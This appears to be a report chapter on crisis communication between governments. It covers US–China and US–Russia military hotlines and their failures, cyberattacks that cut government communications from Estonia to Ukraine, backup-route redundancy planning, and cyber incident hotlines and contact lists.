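### The collision of 2001 and the balloon of 2023

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan island, where the Chinese authorities detained its crew of 24. The defence link did not exist yet, so the American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, phoned the Chinese foreign ministry. Prueher was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, but Freeman and McFarland report that the ministry took 12 hours to answer him.

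Prueher met an assistant foreign minister that evening, and the two diplomats negotiated for ten days over whether the United States would apologise. Prueher then delivered a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the American plane landing without permission. China released the crew. In September, officers from both countries discussed the collision at a special meeting under the maritime agreement.

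By 2023 the defence link had been open for 15 years. On 4 February an American F-22 shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was for spying, and Beijing said it was for weather research. Within hours Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Five days later China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

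Civilian officials restored contact sooner than military officers did. Secretary of State Antony Blinken had cancelled a trip to Beijing over the balloon, but he met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, at a conference in Munich two weeks after the shootdown. At a summit in California that November, Biden and Xi agreed to resume military contact. The two militaries' top officers did not speak again until December, when General Charles Q. Brown held a video call with General Liu Zhenli (The Diplomat, 2024).

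Other American calls had similar results. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship, the phone in Beijing "just rang", according to Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy. Officials made contact about 24 hours later. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio messages asking for its return, and then ignored them. In August 2022 neither Austin nor General Mark Milley could reach his Chinese counterpart during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

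### Seatbelts for speeders

Americans tend to think of a crisis as starting with the collision, but the Chinese argument starts earlier, with the American decision to fly along China's coast. In this view, the United States chooses to run that risk thousands of miles from home, and fear of an accident is one of the few things that might make it keep its distance. A hotline makes an accident less serious, so American crews can come closer and do so more often. This is why the hotline is compared to a seatbelt, which protects a speeding driver but may encourage him to drive faster, when the way to prevent crashes is for him to slow down.

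Freeman and McFarland add that Beijing suspects that agreed rules for such encounters would make American operations look legitimate. In this view, a hotline also distracts from the "root cause" of the danger, which is that Washington does not accept China's political system or respect its core interests. A commentary in China-US Focus describes the United States as prioritizing crisis management and China as focusing on crisis prevention.

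Hu Bo of Peking University contends that Washington and Moscow could be open with each other because their forces were balanced, whereas China is weaker than the United States and cannot safely be as open. A weaker country may gain from leaving its opponent unsure what it will do, and it would lose that advantage by speaking frankly on the phone.

The Chinese system also makes it hard for a general to take the call. Senior political leaders decide together after consulting the relevant parts of the party and state, which can take days. A commander who talks to an American before then may say something the leaders disagree with, and lower-ranking officials risk accusations of foreign influence. Americans think two generals can sort things out between themselves, but in Beijing's view this would require the Chinese general to make policy on the spot.

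Not all Chinese experts accept the case against hotlines. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) cites Yang Yi, a former head of a strategic studies institute at China's National Defense University, who wanted to resume high-level military exchanges to "enhance trust and dispel doubts".

The Americans reply that accidents will happen whoever is to blame, and that a commander who cannot ask what happened has to guess. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, told senators after the balloon incident that the lack of contact was "really dangerous". He accused China of opening and closing channels to show its pleasure or displeasure. Lyle Morris, a former Pentagon official, worried that another collision like the one in 2001 would happen in a much more hostile atmosphere. The United States also believes it has a right to operate where it does, so it would send the planes with or without a hotline.

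The period after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan is a rough test of the seatbelt argument, which holds that a working line makes the Americans bolder. China largely cut off senior military contact from August 2022 to December 2023. If the argument were right, the Americans should have become more careful, but they kept flying surveillance missions near China and sending warships through the Taiwan Strait. This evidence against the argument is not decisive, because the Americans may have expected the line to reopen, and nobody knows how many more missions they would have flown with it open.

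China's other agreements better fit the argument that hotlines encourage risky patrols. In 2023 it agreed to set up a secure defence phone link with Singapore (US Institute of Peace, 2023). Singapore does not patrol the Chinese coast, so the link has no such patrols to encourage. China's leaders evidently do not object to hotlines as such, although signing an agreement with a friendly neighbour is much easier than answering an adversary in a crisis.

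The clearest case of successful contact is Milley's call to reassure his Chinese counterpart in the autumn of 2020. The two militaries had just held by teleconference the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communications. The South China Morning Post's *China-US tension* (2020) reported rumours that the Trump administration might attack islands China claims in the South China Sea. Retired officers and other unofficial contacts had told the Pentagon about Chinese fears.

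Both sides can cite this case. China took the call when it was the one in danger, as one would expect from the seatbelt argument. But the call protected China as much as the United States, and no government can know in advance in which crisis it will want reassurance. China would have lost a good deal if the Pentagon had given up calling by then.

The 2020 call also shows that a Chinese general can get approval to talk, at least when his leaders have had time to consider it. Collective approval explains late answers much better than refusals. The delays of 12 hours in 2001 and 24 hours in 2009 look like the slow consultation that the Chinese describe. The 2023 refusal is harder to explain this way, because Wei's ministry gave a political reason for it, and ten months is far longer than a committee should need to approve a phone call.

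A collective leadership can still reply quickly. Kosygin also needed the support of the rest of the Soviet leadership in 1967, yet he replied to Johnson within minutes at the height of the crisis. Because he replied in writing, his colleagues could agree on the words before he sent them. For this reason, Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's proposal for a text line to Beijing that would let the Chinese side confirm receipt without replying. A duty officer could then at least tell the Americans that their message had arrived, without having to speak for the party.

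This would still leave the problem of turnover. An American officer may spend years getting to know a Chinese general who then disappears. In 2017 the top American officer, General Joseph Dunford, and his Chinese counterpart, General Fang Fenghui, signed an agreement for their staffs to talk directly, which U.S. Indo-Pacific Command described as a way to mitigate crises. Fang lost his job within weeks and later went to prison for corruption. CSIS's *Don't Blink* notes that Xi has since purged several members of China's top military body and that Trump has dismissed senior American officers.

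### Lines that only keep forces apart

When Russia began bombing in Syria in September 2015, its aircraft shared the sky with those of the American-led coalition against Islamic State. That October, the American and Russian militaries signed a memorandum on flight safety and set up a deconfliction line, which helps forces in the same area stay out of each other's way. It ran between the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar and Russia's air base in Syria. Officers used it every day to discuss where aircraft would be, without having to discuss who should govern Syria.

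Even this line depended on individuals. In September 2016, coalition aircraft bombed Syrian government troops by mistake. A Russian officer phoned to report it, but his usual American contact was unavailable, and the officer waited for him instead of telling someone else. According to the US military's investigation, the wait lasted 27 minutes, during which the aircraft carried out 15 of their 37 strikes.

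The line survived a serious political quarrel. In April 2017 the Americans used it to warn Russia before they fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base where Russians were stationed. Russia announced in protest that it was suspending the memorandum, but the two sides were soon cooperating again. In February 2018, American officers asked over the line about fighters advancing on one of their outposts, and the Russian officers said the fighters were not theirs. The Americans then attacked, and Russian mercenaries were among the dead, but the call helped keep the two countries' regular forces from fighting each other.

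In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Pentagon opened a similar line between US European Command in Germany and the Russian defence ministry. American staff tested it regularly. By late November they had used it for one substantive call, about Russian operations near critical infrastructure, according to a US official. They did not use it when a missile landed in Poland that month and killed two people. American pilots were not flying over Ukraine, so the two militaries had little need of the line to keep their forces apart, and the defence ministers discussed larger fears in separate calls.

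The Syrian line worked because both sides accepted, if grudgingly, that the other's aircraft would be there, and both risked losing pilots. China does not accept American patrols off its coast. Beijing would see a daily call to arrange them as consent, which is the concern behind the seatbelt argument.

Attempts to connect regional commanders have moved slowly. Semafor mentioned the idea of a hotline between US Indo-Pacific Command and the Chinese command opposite Taiwan when Austin met the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, in 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed at the California summit on calls between theatre commanders, but none had taken place seven months later, according to China-US Focus. The first call took place in September 2024. Two months later, Dong declined to meet Austin. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the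 first breakdown in a year.

### The memorandum of 2026

Relations between the American and Chinese militaries improved under the second Trump administration. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that the countries would set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate", which Freeman and McFarland called a ritual. The next month American officials pressed for "a wider range" of military communication, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*. In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, told guests at the Chinese embassy that communication was "stronger than it has been in years" (Robson, 2026).

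Xi visited Washington in late September 2026, and the leaders agreed on the channel for AI incidents. At the end of the visit, the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). An AP report carried by ABC News described the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details". The governments have not published a draft of the memorandum.

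The working group on crisis communications first met in 2020 and held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2–3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which relays the Pentagon's account, says the officials discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. It does not mention a signing, and neither did China's defence ministry spokesman when he described the talks on 13 November. On 15 November, the Russian magazine *Profil* relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing negotiations, and that the two sides were trying to finish before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

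Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says they agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations but does not mention the memorandum. China's account of the maritime talks that ended in Shanghai the next day does not mention it either.

The memorandum therefore still appears to be unsigned in early December 2026. The leaders next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami later in the month. If they sign, the clauses to look for are one that sets a reply time much shorter than the 24 hours set in 2015 and one that lets a Chinese duty officer acknowledge a message before the leadership has met.

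## Governments cut off by cyberattack, from Estonia to Ukraine

Officials in Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine wanted to communicate, but cyberattacks disabled networks they relied on. This differs from the unanswered American calls to Beijing, when the phones usually worked. The attacks hit websites, banks, a satellite company and a mobile operator, which officials used to reach the public, their own staff and other countries. None of the attacks is publicly known to have cut a hotline between governments.

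### Estonia, 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and two nights of riots followed. Late on 27 April, attackers began flooding government websites with traffic. This was a denial-of-service attack, in which a server receives so many requests that it cannot answer the genuine ones. The flood does no lasting damage, and the site comes back once the traffic stops or someone filters it out.

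Early on 28 April, Lauri Almann, the top civil servant at the defence ministry, was in a police situation centre with the government's press officers when they found they could not post statements on the government's website. At first they took this for a technical fault. Almann texted the defence minister that the country was under cyberattack and wondered whether the minister would believe it, according to AFCEA's *Cyber Attacks Reveal Lessons*. The government published most of its news online, and foreign news organisations depended on that too because the large ones had no offices in Estonia.

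The attacks lasted about three weeks, but many of the individual outages were short. Hansapank, the largest bank, lost its online service for about an hour and a half on 9 May and for two hours the next day. On 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War, attackers took down as many as 58 sites at once. During the campaign they also briefly blocked calls to the emergency number, and someone posted a forged apology from the prime minister on his party's website. NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia* quotes an interview in which President Toomas Hendrik Ilves said he noticed that the attacks stopped at exactly midnight. He said Estonia's computer emergency team told him that this was how long the attackers had paid for that day. Russia denied any involvement.

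Officials still had text messages, radio and television. Technicians gave the government's servers more capacity, and the police replaced their website with a single plain page. Network operators also blocked much of the traffic from abroad. This helped keep the sites available to Estonians, but many people elsewhere could no longer read them, just when Estonia wanted foreign support. The government asked other countries to host copies of its sites. Many refused because they feared becoming targets.

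Estonia coped partly because officials had decided which services had to stay online and which could go offline, as the security engineer Merike Kaeo recalled in FCW's *What governments can learn from the original Russian cyber attack* (2017). Personal contacts also helped, as Finland's computer emergency team put the Estonians in touch with network operators in other countries, who could stop some of the traffic at its source.

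### Georgia, 2008

In July 2008, an attack made the website of Georgia's president unreachable for more than a day. When war with Russia broke out in August, attackers flooded the sites of the president, parliament, the foreign and defence ministries and several news organisations. The fighting also damaged one internet provider's cable, which ran through the combat zone. Another provider's router was out of service for several days. On 9 August the central bank told all banks to stop offering electronic services, and they did not resume for ten days.

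Georgia had no national team to handle a cyberattack, so the team that served its universities took over. The foreign ministry began publishing its statements on a blog hosted by Google, whose servers could absorb far more traffic than Georgia's. The president's site moved to Atlanta by luck, according to Dark Reading's *Under Cyberattack, Georgia Finds Bullet-Proof Hosting With Google and Elsewhere*. Nino Doijashvili, the Georgian-born head of an Atlanta hosting company, was on holiday in the country when the fighting started. She phoned the government to offer help and moved the site the next day.

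Poland's president gave Georgia space on his website. Estonia sent two experts and hosted the Georgian foreign ministry's site, help that other countries had refused Estonia a year earlier. The experts' report of 14 August, RIA's *Information about cyber attacks in Georgia* (2008), describes the internet as working "quite well" by then, although the mobile network still had problems.

Publishing abroad made Georgia's statements available again, but it also made it harder to tell whether they were authentic. Anyone could open a free blog in a ministry's name, and readers had no official site where they could check the address. The page on the Polish president's website was easier to trust because readers already knew whose site it was. A government can avoid this problem by publishing its fallback addresses before it needs them. Georgia still needed a working internet connection to post anything,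 and Poland helped provide that too.

### Viasat, 2022

On 23 February 2022, an intruder found a working login, after several failed attempts, for a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach a company's internal systems from outside (CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*). The VPN led to servers in northern Italy that controlled KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) blamed a misconfigured VPN device. More than a year later, Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, said the company still did not know how the hackers had first gained access (The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*).

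The hackers moved from the VPN to the part of the network that managed customers' modems, and then to a server that delivered software updates. Early on 24 February, as Russia invaded Ukraine, they used this access to overwrite key data in the modems' memory. The satellite was undamaged, but a wiped modem could not connect to it. The hackers also took over thousands of modems and used them to flood Viasat's servers, which received more than 100,000 requests in five minutes. Modems that lost their connection during the flood could not reconnect, even if their memory was intact.

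The 2022 attack on Viasat's KA-SAT network disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of its 110,000 to 120,000 modems, including most of those active in Ukraine. Customers in Germany, France, Poland, the Czech Republic and the United Kingdom also lost service. The German company Enercon could no longer monitor 5,800 wind turbines remotely, though the turbines kept turning. Viasat fully stabilised the network within several days, but the wiped modems needed a factory reset. By the end of March, the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. Thousands of customers were still offline in May, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

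Governments wanted to know whether their own networks were affected, and only Viasat had the facts. Colaluca recalled that intelligence services he had never dealt with, including some whose languages he did not speak, were asking for hourly updates while his staff fought the attack. Viasat asked the US National Security Agency to handle the governments' requests. A company in this position needs someone to pass on its findings, or answering questions will take up the time of the staff investigating the attack.

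In May 2022, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack. Its military effect is harder to establish. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters in March 2022 that there had been "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many of them took this to mean the army had lost contact with its troops. He later explained in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the armed forces relied mainly on landlines and used satellites only as a backup. The landlines kept working, so leaders and commanders could still reach each other.

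Critics replied that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. But a person who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zero Day that the military had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, and that mobile phones never went down. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) called the effectiveness of the early cyberattacks an open question. Zhora had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but his later account is more specific than the remark that caused alarm. The attack most likely hurt some units but did not cut the government off from its army.

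### Kyivstar, 2023

On the morning of 12 December 2023, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, Kyivstar, stopped working for its roughly 24 million mobile subscribers. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, told Reuters that Russian hackers had been inside Kyivstar's systems since at least May. They had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers, including the core of the operator's network. The core identifies each subscriber and directs each call, so the phone masts were useless without it, even though they were undamaged.

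Ukraine had prepared for the loss of a mobile network. Since the start of the invasion, its operators had let each other's customers roam on their networks in an emergency. But a phone's home operator normally has to confirm the subscriber's account before the phone can roam, and Kyivstar could not do that.

Many people bought SIM cards from other operators. Air-raid warning systems failed in parts of the Kyiv region, and workers in Lviv had to switch off the street lights by hand because the controls used Kyivstar's network. Officials could still use the other operators, landlines and the internet. Vitiuk said the military was not badly affected because it did not rely on the commercial operators. Voice calls began to return the next day, and Kyivstar had restored all services by 20 December.

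### A fire in South Korea, 2025

An accident can disrupt a government as much as a cyberattack can. On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea. Officials lost access to 647 systems, including email, mostly because staff shut them down to protect them from the heat. The fire also destroyed an online drive where civil servants kept their work files, and there was no backup elsewhere. With its own websites down, the government posted notices on commercial sites such as Naver, the country's main search portal. Full recovery took months.

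### Ukraine and Starlink

Two days after the Viasat attack, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Starlink, which belongs to Musk's company SpaceX, provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. The first terminals reached Ukraine on 28 February. By 2025 the country had about 50,000, and the army used them to direct artillery, fly drones and talk to headquarters.

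Starlink kept Ukraine's army connected, but it also meant that a single foreign company could cut off much of the army. In September 2022 Musk refused to turn on coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown over parts of southern Ukraine during an offensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX disputed the report. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", but added that he would never do so.

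A shutdown can also be accidental. On 24 July 2025, a fault in SpaceX's internal software took down Starlink worldwide for about two and a half hours. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces said it had failed along the entire front. Starlink's thousands of satellites did not prevent the outage because they all depended on the same software.

In February 2026, SpaceX deliberately disrupted Starlink service at Ukraine's request, because Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals at the front and on drones. SpaceX began blocking all terminals in Ukraine that were not on an approved list, and many Russian units lost their connections within days. Ukrainian users also had to register their terminals or risk losing service. The change helped Ukraine, but it also showed that one company could disconnect an army's terminals by changing the list of approved devices.

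Replacing Starlink is difficult. Germany has paid for Ukraine to use the European company Eutelsat's satellites, but in April 2025 Ukraine had fewer than 1,000 Eutelsat terminals. The European Union plans its own network, IRIS², for around 2030. But a few hundred terminals from a second company could keep ministries and headquarters in touch if Starlink failed, which would be enough for the government's most important messages.

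### Ranking the routes

Emergency planners often rank their communications as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency, or PACE. Staff learn the order in advance, so that when one route fails, everyone moves to the same next one. A foreign ministry's plan might look like this:

| Rank | Route | What could disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Encrypted phone and email on the ministry's network | Intruders in the network or a cut cable |
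| Alternate | Mobile phones with priority calling | The loss of the operator's core, as at Kyivstar |
| Contingency | Satellite terminals | Jamming, or a failure or refusal by the supplier |
| Emergency | Shortwave radio, then couriers | Jamming for the radio, closed borders for the couriers |

**Priority calling** helps when a public network is working but overloaded, such as after an earthquake or a terrorist attack, when many people phone at once. American officials can enter a code that puts their call ahead of ordinary ones for the next free line or radio channel. This would not have helped on Kyivstar, because the network itself was down.

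Shortwave radio signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, so two stations can communicate across a continent without a cable, a satellite or a phone company between them. CISA coordinates a network of such stations in the United States. Shortwave is slow, needs trained operators and can be jammed. Anyone can listen to it, so sensitive messages need encryption.

*Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (Guerrero, 2019) describes how the United States combines communication routes with different physical weaknesses. A nuclear explosion can black out shortwave radio for minutes to days, but very low frequency signals, which travel along the ground, still get through. American nuclear forces therefore use these signals alongside cables, aircraft and satellites.

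Under the worst conditions, the satellite links need to carry only 75 bits a second, which is enough for text but not for a video call. With the five-bit characters of the old Washington–Moscow hotline, that is 15 characters a second, or about 150 words a minute. Even as a last fallback, a link this slow could send Khrushchev's 3,000-word letter of 1962 in 20 minutes, faster than diplomats could at the time.

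**Couriers and embassies** can carry messages when every electronic route is down or distrusted. International law forbids the host country from opening a diplomatic bag. An embassy may also have its own radio transmitter if the host consents. This fallback tends to disappear as relations worsen, because governments withdraw their diplomats. The United States had moved its embassy staff out of Kyiv before the 2022 invasion. Couriers are most useful before diplomats leave, for delivering encryption keys and radio frequencies.

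Governments also keep copies of their data abroad. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia stores copies of important records, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg. This "data embassy" has protections like those of an ordinary embassy, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter it without Estonia's permission. Ukraine changed its rules to allow storage abroad just before the invasion, then copied about 10 million gigabytes to commercial data centres in other countries. Such copies let a government that loses its buildings restore its services from elsewhere, though they do not carry messages between ministers. South Korean officials could not restore their lost files this way.

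### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a government has three ways to communicate with another capital, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a crisis. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance of an event that disables all three routes, for example because they share a power supply. In the other 95% of cases, the routes fail independently as before. The chance of losing all three is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%, which is about 51 times as high as it was without the shared failure.

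The government has money for a fourth route. Whether this helps depends almost entirely on whether the new route shares the weakness of the others:

| Routes | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Three independent routes | 0.1% |
| Three routes with a 5% shared cause | 5.1% |
| The same three, plus a fourth that shares the cause | 5.0% |
| The same three, plus a fourth that does not share it | 0.5% |
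| The same three, plus a poor fourth that does not share it but fails half the time | 2.5% |

Adding more routes with the shared weakness cannot bring the figure below 5%. Adding a radio that works only half the time helps more than adding any number of excellent satellite links that all need the same power supply. Planners choosing a backup should therefore ask what it has in common with the existing routes before asking how reliable it is.

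Nobody knows the real percentages, and an attacker will deliberately look for the shared weakness, but the numbers are still useful for comparing designs. Ukraine's landlines and Viasat's satellite had little in common, so the army could lose one and keep the other. Kyivstar's customers had a second network in theory, but it needed Kyivstar's records. The Washington–Moscow hotline had a similar weakness after 1978, when its cable and both its satellite circuits met at the Pentagon.

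### Operating in isolation

If a backup is tested only while the main system is running, the tests may miss a cause of failure that the two share. On 5 May 2026 CISA launched the CI Fortify initiative to prepare infrastructure operators for a conflict in which they are under attack and communications are failing. Under the initiative, operators should assume that their phone, internet and other suppliers will be unreliable, and that attackers already have some access to the systems that control their equipment. They should plan to keep working in isolation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. US officials worry in particular that China could sabotage infrastructure to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

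The advice is voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026). CISA has also started assessing how well some operators could manage in isolation, but the regional offices that do much of this work have lost many staff.

On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced more detailed guidance written with Australia and other partners. It is for large organisations such as power and water companies, but a foreign ministry could use most of it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises operators to list every connection to their vital systems and remove hidden dependencies. For example, a control room may have its own network but rely on the head office's servers to check passwords or set the clocks. Similarly, a ministry could buy satellite terminals from a separate company but be unable to log in to them during an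 outage, because the login server is on the network that failed.

The guidance also recommends cutting connections in stages as the threat grows. A power company might first stop staff from logging in to its control systems from home, then disconnect those systems from its offices, and finally from other companies. It should test the isolation of all its vital systems, since testing only some may miss a dependency. It should also keep a paper copy of the plan. If it has to send data over a phone company's network, it should treat that network as potentially hostile and encrypt the data on a separate device first.

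Isolated computers miss security updates, and staff have to move files on portable drives that may carry malicious software. A government ministry that disconnects itself may also become unreachable, so its crisis channel needs to stay connected when everything else goes offline, with its own power, equipment and accounts.

Both governments need compatible backup channels. Georgia's foreign ministry could open a blog without asking its readers to install anything, but a shortwave radio is useless if nobody in the other capital is listening on the right frequency. The two governments therefore have to agree on the order in which they will try their channels, exchange frequencies and keys, and practise switching together. The best test would be to turn off the main line for an hour, without warning the operators, and see whether they reach each other on the next one.

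## Hotlines and contact lists for cyber incidents

When cyberattacks hit Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, officials found much of their foreign help through personal contacts and luck. Governments have since tried to make such help easier to find. The United States agreed to set up communication links for cyber incidents with Russia in 2013 and with China in 2015. Larger groups of states have compiled lists of points of contact, the offices or officials that other states can reach about an incident. Diplomats call these links and lists confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary steps that states take to lower the risk of misreading each other.

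### Three links between Washington and Moscow

Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the US–Russian links in June 2013. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* sets out who would use each one and for what:

| Link | Who is at each end | What it was meant to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Secure voice line | The US Cybersecurity Coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Conversations to manage a crisis arising from a cyber incident |
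| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Duty staff at the State Department and the Russian defence ministry | Formal inquiries about incidents of national concern |
| Computer emergency response teams | The American team, US-CERT, and its Russian counterpart | Technical details of malicious software that seems to come from the other country |

Suppose an American gas company found malicious software controlled by a computer in St Petersburg. Technicians could routinely send that computer's address to their Russian colleagues. If the gas stopped flowing, the State Department could ask through the Centers what Moscow knew, and the Russian duty officers would pass the question to an agency that could answer it. The voice line was for senior officials who feared that the incident was turning into a conflict.

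The Centers already had staff on duty around the clock, and the voice line was to be part of the existing hotline system, so the two governments did not have to build anything large. However, a failure of the hotline system could disable the voice line too.

The officials at the two ends of the voice line had a chance to meet before they needed to use it. According to the American Presidency Project, a joint working group first met in November 2013, chaired by Michael Daniel, the US Cybersecurity Coordinator, and Nikolay Klimashin, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. Washington suspended the group's parent commission a few months later, after Russia annexed Crimea. In 2018 the White House abolished Daniel's old post. In April 2022 Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said that Washington had closed its cybersecurity channel with Moscow. It is unclear whether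 he meant the voice line.

### The warning of 31 October 2016

In 2016 hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party and people close to Hillary Clinton, and websites including WikiLeaks published them. On 7 October the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, and the secretary of homeland security, Jeh Johnson, publicly accused Russia's leadership of trying to interfere with the presidential election. Somebody had also been probing the election systems of several states, mostly from servers belonging to a Russian company, but Clapper and Johnson said they could not yet attribute this to the Russian government.

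The White House wrote to Moscow about the second problem on 31 October, eight days before the vote. It later confirmed contacting the Russian government about malicious activity "targeting U.S. state election-related systems", according to a press report that Election Law Blog quotes. NBC Philadelphia quotes part of the message: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." The Americans added that they would hold Russia to those standards.

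Obama's warning to Russia went by email through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016). NBC reported that it went over the "Red Phone", but the leaders' hotline is a separate system. The White House could have used the hotline, the cyber voice line or an ambassador. Lawfare quotes a senior official as saying that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging". Sending the warning through an office that exists to prevent nuclear war showed how seriously Washington took the matter, without requiring the president to call Putin. But the governments had set up the link for inquiries, and its first known cyber message was this warning.

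The Washington Post reported in June 2017 that Russia confirmed receipt of the message the next day. That was a better result than some American calls to Beijing had produced. Russia sent its answer, a denial, over the same link only after the election, when it could no longer affect the outcome.

People disagree about whether the warning worked partly because they have different kinds of interference in mind. In Project Syndicate's *The Kremlin and the US Election*, the political scientist Joseph Nye distinguished interference in the political process from interference in the voting itself. Anyone who hoped to stop the leaks would call the warning a failure, because WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen emails until the eve of the election, though the warning came too late to stop them anyway. If the aim was to protect the voting, Washington got the result it wanted, since investigators have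 found no evidence that hackers changed any votes.

Obama made roughly this case in December 2016. He said he had told Putin in person in September to "cut it out", and that the United States had seen no further tampering with the election process. But the message of 31 October came after both that conversation and the public accusation, so its effect cannot be separated from theirs. It is also not known whether Russia ever planned to alter votes.

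An intelligence official also criticized the wording, telling NBC that the message was muddled, drew no clear line and named no consequences, and that the Russian response was noncommittal. A vague threat leaves the sender free to choose a response later, but the recipient may conclude that the sender has not decided on one. As president-elect, Donald Trump then weakened the American position further by questioning whether Russia was responsible, making it hard for Moscow to tell which president's view to plan for.

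*Now the Spooks Are Leaking Criticism of Obama's Sole Use* (2016), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, objects to the leak itself and argues that such a channel depends on the leaders of two nuclear-armed states being able to speak frankly without leaks. Encryption cannot protect a message from officials who are entitled to read it. Voters had a strong interest in knowing what their government had done about the interference, but officials who expect to see their words in the news may write the next warning for the public as well as Moscow.

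### The US–China cybercrime hotline

Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2015 to cooperate against cybercrime and to stop hacking for commercial gain. Each government would answer the other's requests for help with investigations, and officials would use a hotline to discuss problems with those requests. According to CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese*, the deal did not cover espionage for national security, even though hackers had recently stolen millions of personnel records from the US government.

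The hotline took a long time to set up. USITO's *US and China Hold Cyber Dialogue* reports that ministers agreed to establish it at their first meeting, in December 2015. By their second meeting, in June 2016, they had settled its scope, purpose and procedures and planned a test before September, according to a summary published by the National Security Archive. CyberScoop reported that the hotline was launched at the third meeting that December, but China Daily's *China, US improve cooperation in cybersecurity* (2016) says the two sides agreed to "improve" the mechanism, suggesting that it already existed. Even if the process ended by September, the negotiations alone took about nine months. In 1963, Washington and Moscow opened the first hotline, which used cables across half of Europe, only ten weeks after signing their agreement.

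The cybercrime hotline is not publicly known to have been used in an emergency. The ministers recommended a fourth meeting in 2017, but the Trump administration replaced their dialogue with a new one. The new dialogue met in October 2017, and the two sides said they would keep using the hotline, but the meetings did not become regular. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, and US officials accused China of breaking its 2015 promise. When Elmgren and Koh listed the channels between the United States and China in 2026, they named the leaders' hotline and the Defense Telephone Link but no cyber hotline. The cybercrime hotline seems to have lapsed without an announcement once the meetings that supervised it stopped.

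The hotline would probably have been of limited use in a crisis anyway. The minister of public security, who runs the police, led the Chinese side of the dialogue. Police can pursue criminal hackers, but they cannot easily answer for the army or the intelligence services, so American officials would have had to find another contact in a serious incident. The United States had already charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014.

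### The OSCE's contacts

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 participating states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. They adopted 11 cyber confidence-building measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* describes the measures as non-binding, although every state made a political commitment to follow them. Under the eighth measure, each state names policy and technical contacts for cyber incidents.

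The 2016 measures deal more directly with cooperation. Daniel Baer, the American diplomat who chaired the negotiations, said in an OSCE statement that the measures would help states respond to attacks on critical infrastructure in more than one country. States also agreed to hold activities in support of "authorized and protected communication channels", according to Digital Watch's *OSCE confidence-building measures to reduce the risks of conflict*. The OSCE has also worked on adapting its own communications network for cyber incidents (OSCE). That network already carries military notifications between capitals, so the OSCE is reusing an existing channel, as Washington and Moscow did with the Centers.

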